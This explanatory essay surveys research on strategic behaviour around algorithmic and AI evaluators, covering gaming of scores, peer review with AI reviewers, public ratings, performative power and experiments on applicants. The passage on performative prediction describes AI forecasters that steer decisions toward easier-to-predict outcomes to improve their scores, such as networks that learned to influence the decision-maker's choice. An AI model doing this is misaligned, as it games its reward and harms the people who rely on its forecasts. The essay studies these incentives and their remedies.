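Gaming makes scores less informative when some people are better at it than others. If every startup adds exactly ten points, the ranking stays the same and the accelerator can subtract ten from everyone. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) model each person as having a "natural action", which is what they would do if nobody were judging, and a "gaming ability", which is how easily they can go beyond it. As the stakes rise, people's actions reveal more about their gaming ability and less about their natural action.

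A simple version has the visible feature equal to

η + mβγ,

where η is the natural level, γ is gaming ability, β is the weight that the evaluator puts on the feature, and m combines the stakes with how easy the feature is to manipulate. If η and γ are unrelated and vary equally across startups, the feature explains a share 1/(1 + m²β²) of the variation in η. With a weight of 1, that share is 80% when m is 0.5, 50% when m is 1 and 20% when m is 2. The evaluator's software is identical in all three cases.

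Publishing scores is one way to raise the stakes for the people scored. *Muddled Information* shows that revealing people's actions to additional observers can leave existing observers with worse information. If an accelerator that had used its scores privately began posting them for investors, the scores could become less useful for its own decisions.

### Committing to use less of the data

Retraining, the obvious response to gaming, falls short of the best result. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) works through the case where m is 1. A naive evaluator, which learned its weight before anybody was gaming, uses a weight of 1. Startups respond, the data get noisier, and retraining lowers the weight to 0.5. Startups then game less, so the next retraining raises it to 0.8. The weight eventually settles at about 0.68, the performatively stable value, which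 is higher than the performatively optimal weight of about 0.59.

Once the evaluator has corrected for the average amount of gaming, its squared error in this example is

(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term is the error from using too little of the data, and the second is the noise from gaming. The error is about 0.32 at a weight of 0.68 and about 0.29 at 0.59. Lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 barely worsens the fit, because 0.68 is already the best fit to the data produced under that weight, but it immediately reduces the incentive to game.

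Retraining accounts for most of the reduction in error here. The naive weight has an error of 1, the same as ignoring the data, and retraining cuts that by two thirds. Moving from the stable weight of 0.68 to the optimal weight of 0.59 removes only about 9% of the remaining error. This further gain can be much larger when the best gamers have the lowest quality. In some of these cases, the stable weight does barely better than ignoring the data, while the optimal weight comes close to perfect accuracy.

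Sticking to the lower weight is the harder part. Once startups have responded to a weight of 0.59, their data are cleaner, and a new regression would give 0.74. An accelerator that retrains every year will be tempted to adopt the higher weight, and founders who expect this will go back to gaming. Competition makes the lower weight even harder to keep, because a bank that deliberately underuses credit data on its own is at a disadvantage to its rivals.

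The argument also assumes that the evaluator cares about η and not much about γ. Frankel and Kartik note that the result can reverse if gaming ability is valuable enough in itself. This could easily happen with startups, since a founder who is good at impressing an evaluator may also be good at impressing investors. An accelerator that predicts fundraising might then want to reward that skill, while one that cares about the product would not.

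A single published score can supply some of the missing commitment. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) models an intermediary that sees several features and passes a single score to a decision maker. The best score underweights some features, to discourage people from distorting them, and overweights others, so that it remains right on average. It underweights a feature more if people differ more in their ability to distort it. This works because the investor sees only the score. If the investor could also see the features, they would undo the weighting, and founders would anticipate that.

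In Ball's model, the investor is therefore better off seeing only the score than seeing all the features behind it. This assumes that the investor can't see the features any other way, which is doubtful when they can ask for the pitch deck. Ball also assumes that the score is a weighted sum of the features and that the ability to distort them is unrelated to quality.

### When authors and reviewers adapt to each other

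In peer review, the evaluators are thousands of people and AI tools that respond to their own incentives, rather than the single designer considered so far. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models authors and reviewers together. Authors do either acceptance-oriented work, which is meant to please reviewers, or exploratory work, which may contribute more but is riskier to submit. Reviewers either check a paper carefully or rely on signals of merit that are easy to spot, such as polish and familiar structure. Humans and AI systems can do any of these things.

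Here x is the share of authors who do acceptance-oriented work, and y is the share of reviews that rely on cheap signals. The advantage of acceptance-oriented over exploratory work is

a0 + a1·y.

The advantage of cheap over careful reviewing is

r0 + r1·x.

The constant a0 combines the difference in the effort needed to produce the two kinds of work with the difference in their chances of acceptance under careful review. If a1 is positive, acceptance-oriented work becomes more attractive as low-effort reviewing spreads. If r1 is positive, low-effort reviewing becomes more attractive as acceptance-oriented work spreads, because there are more papers to review or they take longer to check. Over time, more people adopt whichever practice rewards them more.

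Authors are indifferent when a0 + a1·y = 0, which gives the threshold y* = −a0/a1. Reviewers are indifferent when r0 + r1·x = 0, which gives x* = −r0/r1. Liu and colleagues prove that there are two stable outcomes when a1 and r1 are positive and both thresholds lie strictly between 0 and 1. This means that a0 and r0 must be negative, while a0 + a1 and r0 + r1 must be positive. Each side then prefers whichever practice, good or bad, the other side has adopted.

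With a0 = −1, a1 = 2, r0 = −0.6 and r1 = 2, the thresholds are y* = 0.5 and x* = 0.3.

| Starting shares (x, y) | Authors' advantage from acceptance-oriented work | Reviewers' advantage from cheap review | Where the community ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.2) | −1 + 0.4 = −0.6 | −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 | Exploratory work, careful review |
| (0.6, 0.6) | −1 + 1.2 = 0.2 | −0.6 + 1.2 = 0.6 | Acceptance-oriented work, cheap review |

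Both communities have the same rules, costs and rewards, and differ only in where they start. In the community that starts at (0.2, 0.2), both shares fall, which makes both bad practices even less attractive, so the shares keep falling toward zero. In the community that starts at (0.6, 0.6), both shares rise toward one.

If only one share is above its threshold, the outcome depends on which group adapts faster. At (0.6, 0.2), authors are leaving acceptance-oriented work while reviewers are moving toward shortcuts. If the two groups adjust at the same speed, x drops below 0.3 while y is still about 0.36, and the community recovers. If reviewers adjust twice as fast, y passes 0.5 first and the community ends up in the bad state. AI tools might well speed up reviewers, who can switch to AI-written reviews in an afternoon, whereas authors need years to switch research programs.

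The game explains how a community gets stuck in the acceptance-oriented state, but calling that state bad requires an assumption about the scientific value of acceptance-oriented papers. In Liu and colleagues' main numerical example, venues accept 65% of papers in either state, but an accepted acceptance-oriented paper has a scientific value of 0.6 and an accepted exploratory one has a value of 1. When researchers shift from exploratory to acceptance-oriented papers, the value of accepted work per submission therefore falls from 0.65 to 0.39, with no change in the number of publications. If they set the value of acceptance-oriented papers at 1.2 instead, the same shift raises it to 0.78.

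### Why a temporary reform can last

A community at (0.6, 0.6) can escape if a venue rewards careful reviewing. A reward s changes the reviewers' comparison to r0 + r1·x − s. With the numbers above, any permanent reward over 1.4 would make careful review the better choice for reviewers even if every author were acceptance-oriented. A permanent program of independent careful audits would also work if it covered more than half of submissions, because authors would then get low-effort reviews too rarely to benefit from them.

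A smaller, temporary reward can be enough. With a reward of 1 and authors and reviewers adjusting at the same speed, the share of low-effort reviews, y, falls from the start. The share of authors doing acceptance-oriented work, x, rises to about 63%, then falls once y drops below 0.5. After (x, y) reaches about (0.52, 0.29), the venue can stop paying without the community reverting. If it stops at (0.6, 0.4), the community returns to where it started. If it waits until (0.43, 0.20), reviewers start to put in less effort, but authors are leaving acceptance-oriented work so quickly that x falls below 0.3 before y can climb back to 0.5. From then on, authors' and reviewers' choices sustain each other without the reward.

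A venue should therefore end such a program when behavior has changed enough, which may be well after its budget runs out. Stopping too early wastes the money, and even a clear improvement during a pilot can fade once the pilot ends.

The four payoff values here are illustrative, as are those that Liu and colleagues use. None of these numbers comes from a real conference, and time in the model does not correspond to calendar time. The model has two stable outcomes because a1 and r1 are both positive. The trap disappears if authors' returns stop depending on how reviewers behave, or if reviewers' workload stops depending on what authors write. When Liu and colleagues let acceptance-oriented authors submit twice as many papers, the careful state stopped being stable, because acceptance-oriented work then had the higher payoff even when every review was careful.

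The evidence for the loop is uneven. In *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 230 publications and institutional records and found the strongest support for three claims: AI-assisted writing and reviewing have grown, people manipulate AI reviewers, and venues have introduced new rules. There is much less direct evidence on how authors adapt after the rules change, which one would need to know to predict whether a reform will last.

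### Does careless reviewing reward polish?

*Buying the Right to Monitor* (Hakobyan, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about the same problem because it changes one assumption. Low-effort reviewing rewards papers that look good in Liu and colleagues' game. Hakobyan instead assumes that a reviewer who submits an AI-written report without reading the paper contributes pure noise, so polishing the paper doesn't help.

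Reviewers in this model can decline an invitation, accept and do the work, or accept and submit an AI report. In the baseline example, a reviewer loses 0.08 by accepting and gains 0.25 in reputation from a report that looks convincing. For an AI report, the gain is 0.25 times the AI's capability, which ranges from 0 to 1. This gain offsets the loss once capability reaches 0.08/0.25 = 0.32. At that point the share of reviewers who do the work drops from 100% to 12.5%.

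The share of careful reviewers drops at that moment because people who used to decline now accept and let the AI write the report, not because any careful reviewer has stopped working. A journal would no longer have trouble recruiting reviewers, but its reviews would become mostly worthless.

Authors gain from this. The journal accepts the same fraction of papers as before, so polishing never helps authors as a group, and they can now do less of it. The editor loses because the reports are less informative about quality. Hakobyan concludes that the editor should accept fewer papers before the threshold, then accept more and pay for AI detection after it. Detection removes some of the empty reports, which makes polishing worthwhile again and leaves authors worse off, so the editor compensates them with a higher acceptance rate.

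That last step depends on Hakobyan's requirement, imposed on political grounds, that reforms leave authors no worse off than they would be without them. Without this requirement, the editor would have no reason to accept more papers, since greater selectivity always raises the average quality of accepted papers in the model. The advice to tighten before the threshold doesn't always hold either. In the example, it no longer applies when a publication is worth 0.6 to an author instead of 1. The model also assumes that polishing never improves a paper and that reviewers don't anticipate detection.

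In the notation of the author-reviewer game, Hakobyan's a1 would be negative and r1 would be zero, since reviewers' choices depend on AI capability and not on what authors do, and the model has no trap. Experiments have found that AI reviewers often raise their scores when someone rewrites a paper without changing its findings. This favors Liu and colleagues' assumption wherever an AI report carries real weight in the decision.

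### Checking claims instead of predicting scores

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) argues that AI reviewers should check claims, for example by testing whether a paper's code does what the paper says, instead of aiming to agree with human scores, the usual goal. Its model starts from "verification pressure", the amount of checking that incoming claims require divided by the amount the community can do. If the pressure is 3, the checking rate q, which is the share of claims reviewers can check, is 1/3. For the rest, reviewers rely on proxies, which equal the true value plus an error.

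The correlation between score and truth is then

1/√(1 + (1 − q)²r),

where r is the variance of the proxy error divided by the variance of true value. With r = 1 and q = 1/3, the correlation is 0.83. The formula is probably too kind. It gives every paper a blend of a checked score and a proxy score, whereas the stated assumption is that reviewers check some papers and not others. In that case (1 − q)² should be (1 − q), and the correlation drops to 0.77.

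Authors in the model divide their effort between truth and appearance. They put nothing into truth when

(1 − q)γ ≥ f′(0),

where γ is the return on appearance in an unchecked review and f′(0) is the return on the first bit of honest effort. If f′(0) is 1 and γ is 1.5, this happens once q falls to 1/3, which is the same point at which scores still had a correlation of about 0.8 with the truth. A venue could therefore look reliable when its authors already have no reason to do careful work. You and colleagues conclude that a venue's prestige is a record of low pressure in the past and gives no protection against a flood of AI-written claims.

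The two halves of the model are not fully consistent, however. The correlation is calculated as if the spread of true value among submissions were fixed, but that spread would surely change if every author stopped trying. The researchers also call collapse a "mathematical inevitability", which is true only if checking capacity stays fixed while claims multiply and appearance gets easier to fake. They themselves propose using AI to raise that capacity. If this worked, it would also weaken the trap in the author-reviewer game, because reviewers who can check a claim with little effort have less to gain from a shortcut when submissions pile up.

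## Theory: how audiences follow a score, and what the evaluator gains from that

An investor who reads a published score knows that other investors have read it too. An investor who cares what the others will do can give the score more weight than its accuracy warrants. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, showed that this happens even when everyone reasons correctly.

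In their model, each person wants to match an unknown fact and also wants to be close to what everyone else does. For investors, the fact might be a startup's quality on a scale from 0 to 100, and the action a valuation on the same scale. An investor's best choice is

(1 − r) × (estimate of the quality) + r × (estimate of the average valuation),

where r, between 0 and 1, is the weight on matching the others.

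Suppose the public score is 80, and one investor's private reading, from meeting the founders, is 40. If the two are equally accurate, the investor's best estimate of the quality is 60. The other investors' private readings should center on the true quality, so the investor expects those readings to average 60 as well. The others will also average their readings with the score, so the investor expects their estimates to average 70. By the same reasoning, they will expect one another's estimates to average about 75, and each further step halves the remaining distance to 80. When r is 0.5, the resulting valuation is about 67, which gives the score two thirds of the weight, although its accuracy justifies only half. When r is 0.75, the valuation is 72 and the score has four fifths of the weight.

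In general, the score's weight is α/(α + (1 − r)β), where α is the score's precision and β is the precision of a private reading. Precision is one divided by the variance of the error. An investor who gives a private reading only a fifth of the weight has less reason to pay for one, so public scores can discourage independent research.

In *Credit Ratings and Investments*, Bayona, Peia and Vlahu (2023) found laboratory evidence for this mechanism by comparing experimental bond markets with and without a rating agency. Ratings strongly affected investment. Where funding affected firms' performance, ratings worked mainly by changing investors' beliefs about each other rather than about the firms.

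### When a public score does harm

Everyone who follows a score shares its error, whereas private errors differ from one investor to the next. Morris and Shin measure the damage by the average squared distance between investors' actions and the truth. They find that a slightly more precise score increases this distance whenever α/β is below (2r − 1)(1 − r), where α is the precision of the score, β is the precision of each investor's private information, and r is the weight investors put on matching one another's actions.

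Svensson (2006) pointed out in *Social Value of Public Information*, a comment on their paper, that this condition rarely holds. The right-hand side peaks at one eighth, when r is 0.75. The table gives the errors for that case, with a private error variance of 1.

| Precision of the score relative to a private reading | Squared error when investors also try to match each other | Squared error if they weighted by accuracy alone |
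|---|---|---|
| No score | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One eighth | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| One half | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Equal | 0.68 | 0.50 |

Improving a score therefore helps once it has more than an eighth of the precision of a private reading. Publishing a score at all requires more precision, because in this case a score less than half as precise as a private reading does more harm than publishing nothing. Svensson argued that central banks, the original application, easily meet such thresholds because they spend far more on data than any private forecaster.

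That argument is less convincing for startups. An AI evaluator working from a ten-page application may well have less than half as much information, in this sense, as an investor who has spent a month with the founders. Preprints are probably closer to the central-bank case, since most readers haven't studied the papers they are choosing between.

In a reply to Svensson, Morris, Shin and Tong (2006) accepted his conclusions but noted that the precision a public signal needs before publishing it helps rises toward that of a private reading as r approaches 1. They also questioned the assumption that public and private errors are unrelated. In their example, a central bank can publish either of two signals. One has half the error variance of the other but shares an error with people's private readings. When r is 0.5, the average squared error is 0.39 with the more precise signal and 0.35 with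 the less precise one. Svensson thought a smaller shared error was more sensible, and with his figure the more precise signal gives the lower average squared error.

The size of the shared error matters for AI evaluators because an evaluator trained on past reviews may have learned the reviewers' prejudices. Even if its scores are quite precise, they could do harm by confirming a mistake that most readers already make.

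The harm from overweighting a score also depends on whether matching other people benefits society. In Morris and Shin's model it doesn't, because whoever guesses the crowd better gains at someone else's expense. Funders who chase each other's picks for prestige resemble this case. *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) shows that when one person's investment makes other people's investments more productive, people instead coordinate too little. A more precise public signal then always helps, even though total investment may swing more with the signal's errors. Investors in a startup that will fail without a full funding round are in a similar position.

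### Accurate ratings that cause different outcomes

A credit rating can change what a borrower pays as well as what investors think. *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso, 2011) models a firm whose interest payments rise when its rating falls. Such terms are common. In a 2002 survey that Manso cites, 87.5% of firms told the rating agency Moody's that their contracts included them.

The firm's owners keep paying until cash flow falls below a level they choose, and then default. The agency cares only about accuracy, and each of its ratings stands for a range of default probabilities over a fixed period. If it lowers the rating, interest goes up, the owners default at a higher level of cash flow, and default becomes more likely, which makes the lower rating accurate. A higher rating can likewise become accurate by lowering interest and making default less likely, so one firm may have several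 equilibria, all with accurate ratings. In Manso's base case, expected losses from bankruptcy are about 10% of the firm's asset value in the harshest equilibrium and close to zero in the mildest.

The agency can't choose between these equilibria on accuracy alone. Manso therefore argues that agencies should also care whether the firm survives, and that a small fee from the firms they rate would give them a reason to do so. Critics blame such fees for inflated ratings, and Manso's argument holds only if the fee matters much less to the agency than its reputation.

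Stress tests push agencies the other way, toward harsher ratings. An agency may give a firm a bad rating because it finds that the firm couldn't survive the higher interest that rating would bring. When there are several equilibria, a small piece of bad news can also lower a firm's rating by several grades at once, a pattern known as a credit cliff.

The same logic applies to a startup that needs several investors. In an illustrative case, five investors each consider putting in 1 unit of money, which will return 3 if the startup succeeds. It succeeds 60% of the time if at least three of them invest and 5% of the time otherwise. An investor's expected return is 1.8 if at least two others invest and 0.15 if fewer do, so investing pays only if the chance of at least two others investing is above about 52%.

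Suppose the evaluator publishes 0.6 and each investor takes this as a sign that the others will invest. All five invest, and 0.6 is correct. If the evaluator publishes 0.05, all five stay away, and that score is correct too. The investors don't have to believe that the evaluator understands the product, as long as each thinks the others will follow its score. If their confidence in each other falls from 53% to 50%, the funding round fails. A stress test would be especially destructive, because hardly any young company survives if all its investors stay away.

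### How far an evaluator can move people

Morgenstern had already noticed in 1928 that a monopoly forecast affects events differently from one of several competing forecasts, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, turn this into a quantity that researchers can measure:

P = sup over f of (1/N) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Performative power is the largest average change in participants' data that the evaluator could cause by changing its scoring rule. The sum runs over the N participants. For a participant u, z(u) is their current data, and z_f(u) is what their data would be if the evaluator switched to scoring rule f. The function dist measures the size of the change, E averages over chance, and sup takes the largest result across the rules the evaluator could choose.

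Suppose an accelerator could start rewarding either pilot customers, which would shift six hours of the average founder's week, or demo videos, which would shift two. If those are its only options, its performative power over founders' time is six hours a week. A researcher who has measured only the effect of demo videos knows that this power is at least two hours. The definition applies equally to investors, with dist measuring how much money they move.

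Performative power also limits how much more an evaluator can gain by steering people toward predictable behavior than by learning from the data it has. Every dataset that one of its rules could produce is within P of the current data, so any two of them are at most 2P apart. If the error changes by at most L per unit of movement in the data, moving between two such datasets changes any rule's error by at most 2LP. The rule that fits past data best can therefore have up to 2LP more error once deployed than it had on that data, and the performatively optimal rule can have up to 2LP less. The gap between their errors once deployed is thus at most 4LP, which is zero if nobody follows the evaluator.

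The evaluator has less of this power when the people it scores have alternatives. In the earlier pass-mark example, acceptance was worth 1 and each extra point cost 0.05, so a startup would add up to 20 points to get in. If the same startup has another source of money worth 0.7, acceptance gains it only 0.3 more, and it will add at most six points. Personalized rules increase the evaluator's power, because a separate pass mark for each startup can get every one of them to add as many points as it is willing to, while a common mark moves only the startups just below it.

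Performative power can fall to zero when two accelerators compete. In Hardt and colleagues' model, startups go to whichever accelerator has the lower pass mark, and each accelerator can use only rules that at least break even. The accelerators undercut each other until neither can lower its mark further without losing money. If one then raises its mark, its applicants go to the other, where the mark is the same one they already had to meet. Neither accelerator can therefore change how startups behave without losing money.

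When power is zero, founders still game the evaluation by polishing their applications to reach the common mark. The result requires that applicants regard the two services as identical and can freely choose between them. It would fail if investors read only one of the two lists.

Hardt and colleagues show that when many evaluators share a population equally and each has little influence, their equilibrium approaches a performatively stable point of the whole system. No single evaluator can steer the population, but their combined judgments still influence it. If the evaluators collude or have the same owner, they regain the power of a monopoly.

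Competition between evaluators can make outcomes worse when the audience combines their scores instead of choosing between them. In Manso's model, only the equilibrium with the most defaults remains if interest payments depend on the lowest of several ratings, and only the one with the fewest remains if they depend on the highest. Averaging the ratings leads to immediate default under some conditions. The effect of a second startup evaluator may therefore depend on whether investors reject a startup over one bad score.

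### When many funders use one model

Competing funders may also license the same AI model, so an update to it moves them all at once. Even without any steering, their errors stop canceling out. Suppose 20 investors judge a startup independently, each with an error variance of 1, so that their average judgment has an error variance of 0.05. If they all switch to one AI evaluator with an error variance of 0.25, each investor's judgment becomes four times as precise, but the error variance of the average rises fivefold to 0.25.

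Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) called this problem algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of growing a single crop, which lets one disease ruin a whole region. They showed that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of a group's decisions even when it is more accurate than each member's own judgment and nothing unusual goes wrong.

Whether funders lose by sharing an evaluator depends on which errors do more harm. Suppose three funders each misjudge 20% of startups, independently. All three will reject a given good startup 0.8% of the time, but at least one will fund a given bad startup 49% of the time. If they all follow one evaluator that misjudges 10%, both figures become 10%. Sharing looks sensible if failed projects do the most harm. It looks much worse in basic research, where one missed discovery may matter more than several wasted grants.

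By Morris and Shin's argument, funders who all see one score and care about each other's decisions can drift into a monoculture without giving up their own judgment.

### What a reward for accuracy encourages

An evaluator that competes on its track record may benefit from causing one outcome instead of another. In the earlier funding-cutoff example, the project's chance of success would match the published score whether the evaluator published 0.1 or 0.8. When the chance of success matches a score p, the expected squared error is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for 0.1 and 0.16 for 0.8. The evaluator therefore does better by publishing 0.1, and the funder loses a project that would have had an 80% chance of success if the evaluator had published 0.8.

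This could happen without anyone intending it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists several routes, including AI systems that search for the prediction with the best expected score, and economic competition between systems. In this example, a company that pilots two versions of an evaluator and keeps the one with the lower error would keep the pessimistic one. Ordinary retraining doesn't create this incentive, because it fits the evaluator to existing data without regard to how the evaluator will affect future data.

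Hudson also describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. The prediction with the best expected score is exactly 70%, because that is the closest a prediction can get to 90% without triggering the extra care. These patients therefore don't receive it, and nine in ten of them die.

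Statisticians normally encourage honest forecasts with a proper scoring rule, such as squared error, under which forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. This assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. When it does, an honest forecast is a fixed point, meaning that it matches the forecaster's beliefs after it has been made. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) proves that every strictly proper rule then fails in some cases, even where there is only one fixed point and the world dampens the forecast's influence. Under mild conditions, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point.

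Squared error shows why. If a score p leads to a success rate q, the expected error is

q(1 − q) + (q − p)².

At a fixed point the second term is zero, and a small misreport hardly increases it. The misreport also shifts q, which changes the first term by more unless q is one half. Suppose the success rate is 0.24 + 0.2p, so that the only fixed point is 0.3. The expected error there is 0.210. A forecaster who publishes 0.233 instead causes a success rate of 0.287 and gets an expected error of 0.207. The error falls only slightly, but the published score is more than five percentage points below the resulting success rate. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts in simple settings and often found errors of more than five to ten percentage points.

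### Can better scoring rules restore honesty?

For yes-or-no outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a scoring rule that keeps the report with the highest expected score as close to the truth as the principal, the person who pays for the forecast, likes. The principal must know an upper limit on how strongly outcomes respond to the forecast. The rule makes accuracy exponentially more valuable at some probabilities than at others, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with the same guarantee does this too. A human forecaster might earn millions of dollars for precision near two thirds and a few cents near one half. An AI system trained on this rule might never learn to predict well near one half.

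Under the rule, the forecaster also has a preference between fixed points. When several scores would each come true if published, the forecaster still does best by aiming for the highest or the lowest. A funder could make the highest chance of success the best choice, but the forecaster would then have a motive other than honesty.

With three or more outcomes, such as failure, survival and rapid growth, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When the forecast has little influence, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to that influence. Oesterheld and colleagues instead suggest changing what the forecaster optimizes. Retraining, no-regret learning and prediction markets with many small traders all lead to fixed points or close to them under suitable conditions, and none selects a fixed point for being easy to predict. These methods remove the forecaster's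 motive to steer the outcome, but they don't make a good outcome more likely.

Hudson's solution is to have at least two forecasters compete. Each makes conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a good result if the funder backs project A and the chance if it backs project B. The funder then acts, and each forecaster receives its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others.

A single forecaster would have a reason to lie here. Suppose project A would succeed 50% of the time and project B 25%. B's result is easier to predict, so the forecaster can claim that A's chance is only 20%, get B chosen and earn a better score. A competitor can prevent this by truthfully reporting 50% for A, because the funder goes by the more favorable forecast for each project and so chooses A. The liar's expected squared error is then 0.34 and the competitor's is 0.25, so under zero-sum scoring the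 competitor's expected score is 0.09 and the liar's is −0.09. If both are honest, their expected scores are zero whichever project the funder chooses, so neither gains from influencing the choice. Hudson proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind can remove the incentive to influence the choice whatever the funder's preferences.

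The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Hudson relaxed this assumption in a toy experiment with eight actions and eight outcomes, in which slightly different versions of a neural network competed. Networks trained without competition learned to influence the decision-maker's choice. They became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. Zero-sum training prevented this and also reduced the behavior in networks that had already learned it.

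The basic method strictly rewards honesty only about the action the funder takes, so a funder who also wants reliable forecasts for rejected projects has to fund some of them at random. The list of actions must also be detailed enough to cover everything the forecast could influence. A funder who decides alone might manage this, but the author of a public ranking can't list every combination of decisions that thousands of investors might make. Competition also gives forecasters no reason to correct an error they share, which could be a serious limitation if both forecasters run on the same model.

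## Experiments on people who know an algorithm is scoring them

In experiments, researchers have measured how job applicants, phone users and players of a money game respond to algorithmic scoring. Some participants knew only that an AI would judge them, while others knew the scoring rule or saw a prediction about themselves.

### Describing yourself to an AI

Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, report twelve studies with 13,342 participants. They expected people to assume that AI values analysis over intuition, and so to present themselves as more analytical when an AI is judging them. They call this the AI assessment effect.

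In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college. The researchers told about half of them that an AI would assess how they approached a task, and told the rest that a person would. On seven-point scales, the AI group averaged 6.00 for analytical thinking and 4.20 for intuitive thinking, compared with 5.59 and 4.82 for the group told a person would assess them. Both differences are a little over 0.4 standard deviations. In a sample of 1,166 people representative of the US population by age, gender and ethnicity, the effect was 0.30 standard deviations.

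People also adjust their answers for human judges, but less than they do for AI ones. In another study, the average analytical rating was 5.42 when nobody was assessing the participants, 5.60 when a person was and 5.85 when an AI was.

Answers on a rating scale had no consequences for participants, so the researchers then told 1,789 people that a ranking task would decide who joined an exclusive research pool. Participants ranked eight traits, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The ranks of the four analytical traits add up to 18 if the two kinds are evenly mixed, and a lower total means the participant ranked the analytical traits higher. The median total was 18 with a human assessor and 16 with an algorithm, a difference equal to moving one analytical trait up two places.

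The effect disappeared when people questioned their assumption about AI. Participants who first wrote down why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong ranked analytical traits about as high as people facing a human assessor did. Those who wrote about why an algorithm might be able to assess emotion and intuition ranked the analytical traits slightly lower still. This is good evidence that the belief causes the response, but in the first of these experiments 196 people dropped out of the writing group and fewer than 30 dropped out of each other group, so those who stayed may have been unusually willing to reconsider. Telling participants that AI would handle the early stages and a human would make the final decision cut the effect by about half.

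To estimate the effect on hiring, Goergen and colleagues imagined an employer that accepts anyone with an analytical rating above 6. At that cutoff, 27% of participants would get the job only if an AI assessed them. Other cutoffs gave a similar pattern. AI assessment probably explains only part of the 27%, because some people would have crossed the cutoff anyway when they answered the same questions again days later. An employer with a fixed number of places would also see less change in whom it hires if everyone's rating shifted by a similar amount.

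None of the studies tests whether people are right to believe that AI evaluators reward analytical qualities, and Goergen and colleagues acknowledge that the belief may be wrong. If it is correct, applicants who stress their analytical side are gaming the evaluator. If it is mistaken, they distort the evaluator's data for no benefit and may hide qualities that would have helped them. A mistaken belief could also last a long time, because employers seldom explain their rejections.

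These experiments isolate how people respond to being told that an AI is judging them. Participants received no scores and had no series of applications to learn from, and the evaluator never retrained on their answers. The evidence from real job seekers is weaker. Among 1,421 applicants who took a recruitment company's game-based test, those who suspected that an algorithm was assessing them were slightly more likely to say they had adjusted their behavior, with a correlation of 0.12. On the freelancing site Upwork, 278 people applied for one of two versions of an event-planning job. Those who expected an AI assessor rated themselves 0.39 points more analytical on a seven-point scale, but the researchers could not guarantee random assignment.

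### Deciding whether to apply

An AI evaluator can also change its data by discouraging people from applying. *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026) tested this with 1,191 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant wrote a short application about their motivation, strategy and performance in an arithmetic task. They then chose between a guaranteed £4 and a chance to compete for £16, which went to the highest-scoring applicant in a group of four. On average, competing earns more than the guaranteed £4 for anyone with more than a one-in-four chance of coming first.

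Each participant made this choice once for each of four kinds of evaluator: a human, OpenAI's GPT-4o, a human advised by GPT-4o, and GPT-4o advised by a human. When GPT-4o decided alone rather than a human alone, the share who applied fell from 33.1% to 30.0% among men and from 33.4% to 28.8% among women. When a human decided with GPT-4o's advice, the drop was not statistically significant for men or women. When GPT-4o decided with human advice, the drop was significant only for women.

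Irlenbusch and colleagues conclude that AI evaluation deters women more, but their evidence for a gender difference is weak. The drops for women and men differ by only 1.4 percentage points. The reported p-values imply a standard error of roughly 2.4 points for this difference, so it could easily be due to chance.

Competitiveness seems to matter more. Participants had earlier chosen between a fixed payment for each correct sum and a tournament that paid four times as much, but only to the winner. Among people who avoided the tournament, replacing the human with GPT-4o lowered applications by 4.5 points for men and 4.2 for women. Among those who entered it, men's applications hardly changed and women's fell by 5.4 points, though that drop was not statistically significant. Any overall gender difference therefore comes from the competitive participants.

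The researchers also had scores for the people who chose not to apply, so they could check whether those people had judged their chances accurately. Non-competitive women received the best evaluations of any group from GPT-4o, but they underestimated their chances under AI evaluation, and only 19% applied when GPT-4o was the sole evaluator. The abstract describes them as the group that applied least often, although the paper reports a lower rate, 16%, for non-competitive men.

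The direction of the effect may depend on what applicants think of the human alternative. Irlenbusch and colleagues cite field research by Avery and colleagues (2024), who found that the prospect of AI assessment could more than double the share of women among top applicants for technology jobs. Those women expected AI to be less prejudiced than a human. Applicants also learn something about the employer from a real advertisement that mentions AI, whereas the laboratory experiment changed only the evaluator. Participants in the experiment considered all four evaluators side by side, which real applicants rarely do, and this may have exaggerated the differences.

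This experiment isolates the decision to enter. It had one round, no feedback and stakes of at most £16, and GPT-4o did not learn from the results. If an evaluator were retrained on real applicants, its data would leave out the people it had deterred, much as the bank's data include only the loans it approved.

### Knowing the rule

Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2026), in *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior*, advise employers to be more open about what their AI evaluates. Openness could correct mistaken beliefs, but it would also show people what to game. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, measured the downside of that openness in a field experiment in Kenya, where many lenders set credit limits based on how applicants use their phones.

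The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded their calls, texts and other activity. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid participants by mobile money according to how they used their phones each week. The first rules each rewarded a single behavior. One offered 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) per incoming call, up to 250 shillings.

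They used the responses to estimate what each behavior costs to manipulate. Suppose a rule pays β cents per unit of a behavior, and changing that behavior by Δ units costs a person ½cΔ² in effort and expense. The person's net gain is

βΔ − ½cΔ²,

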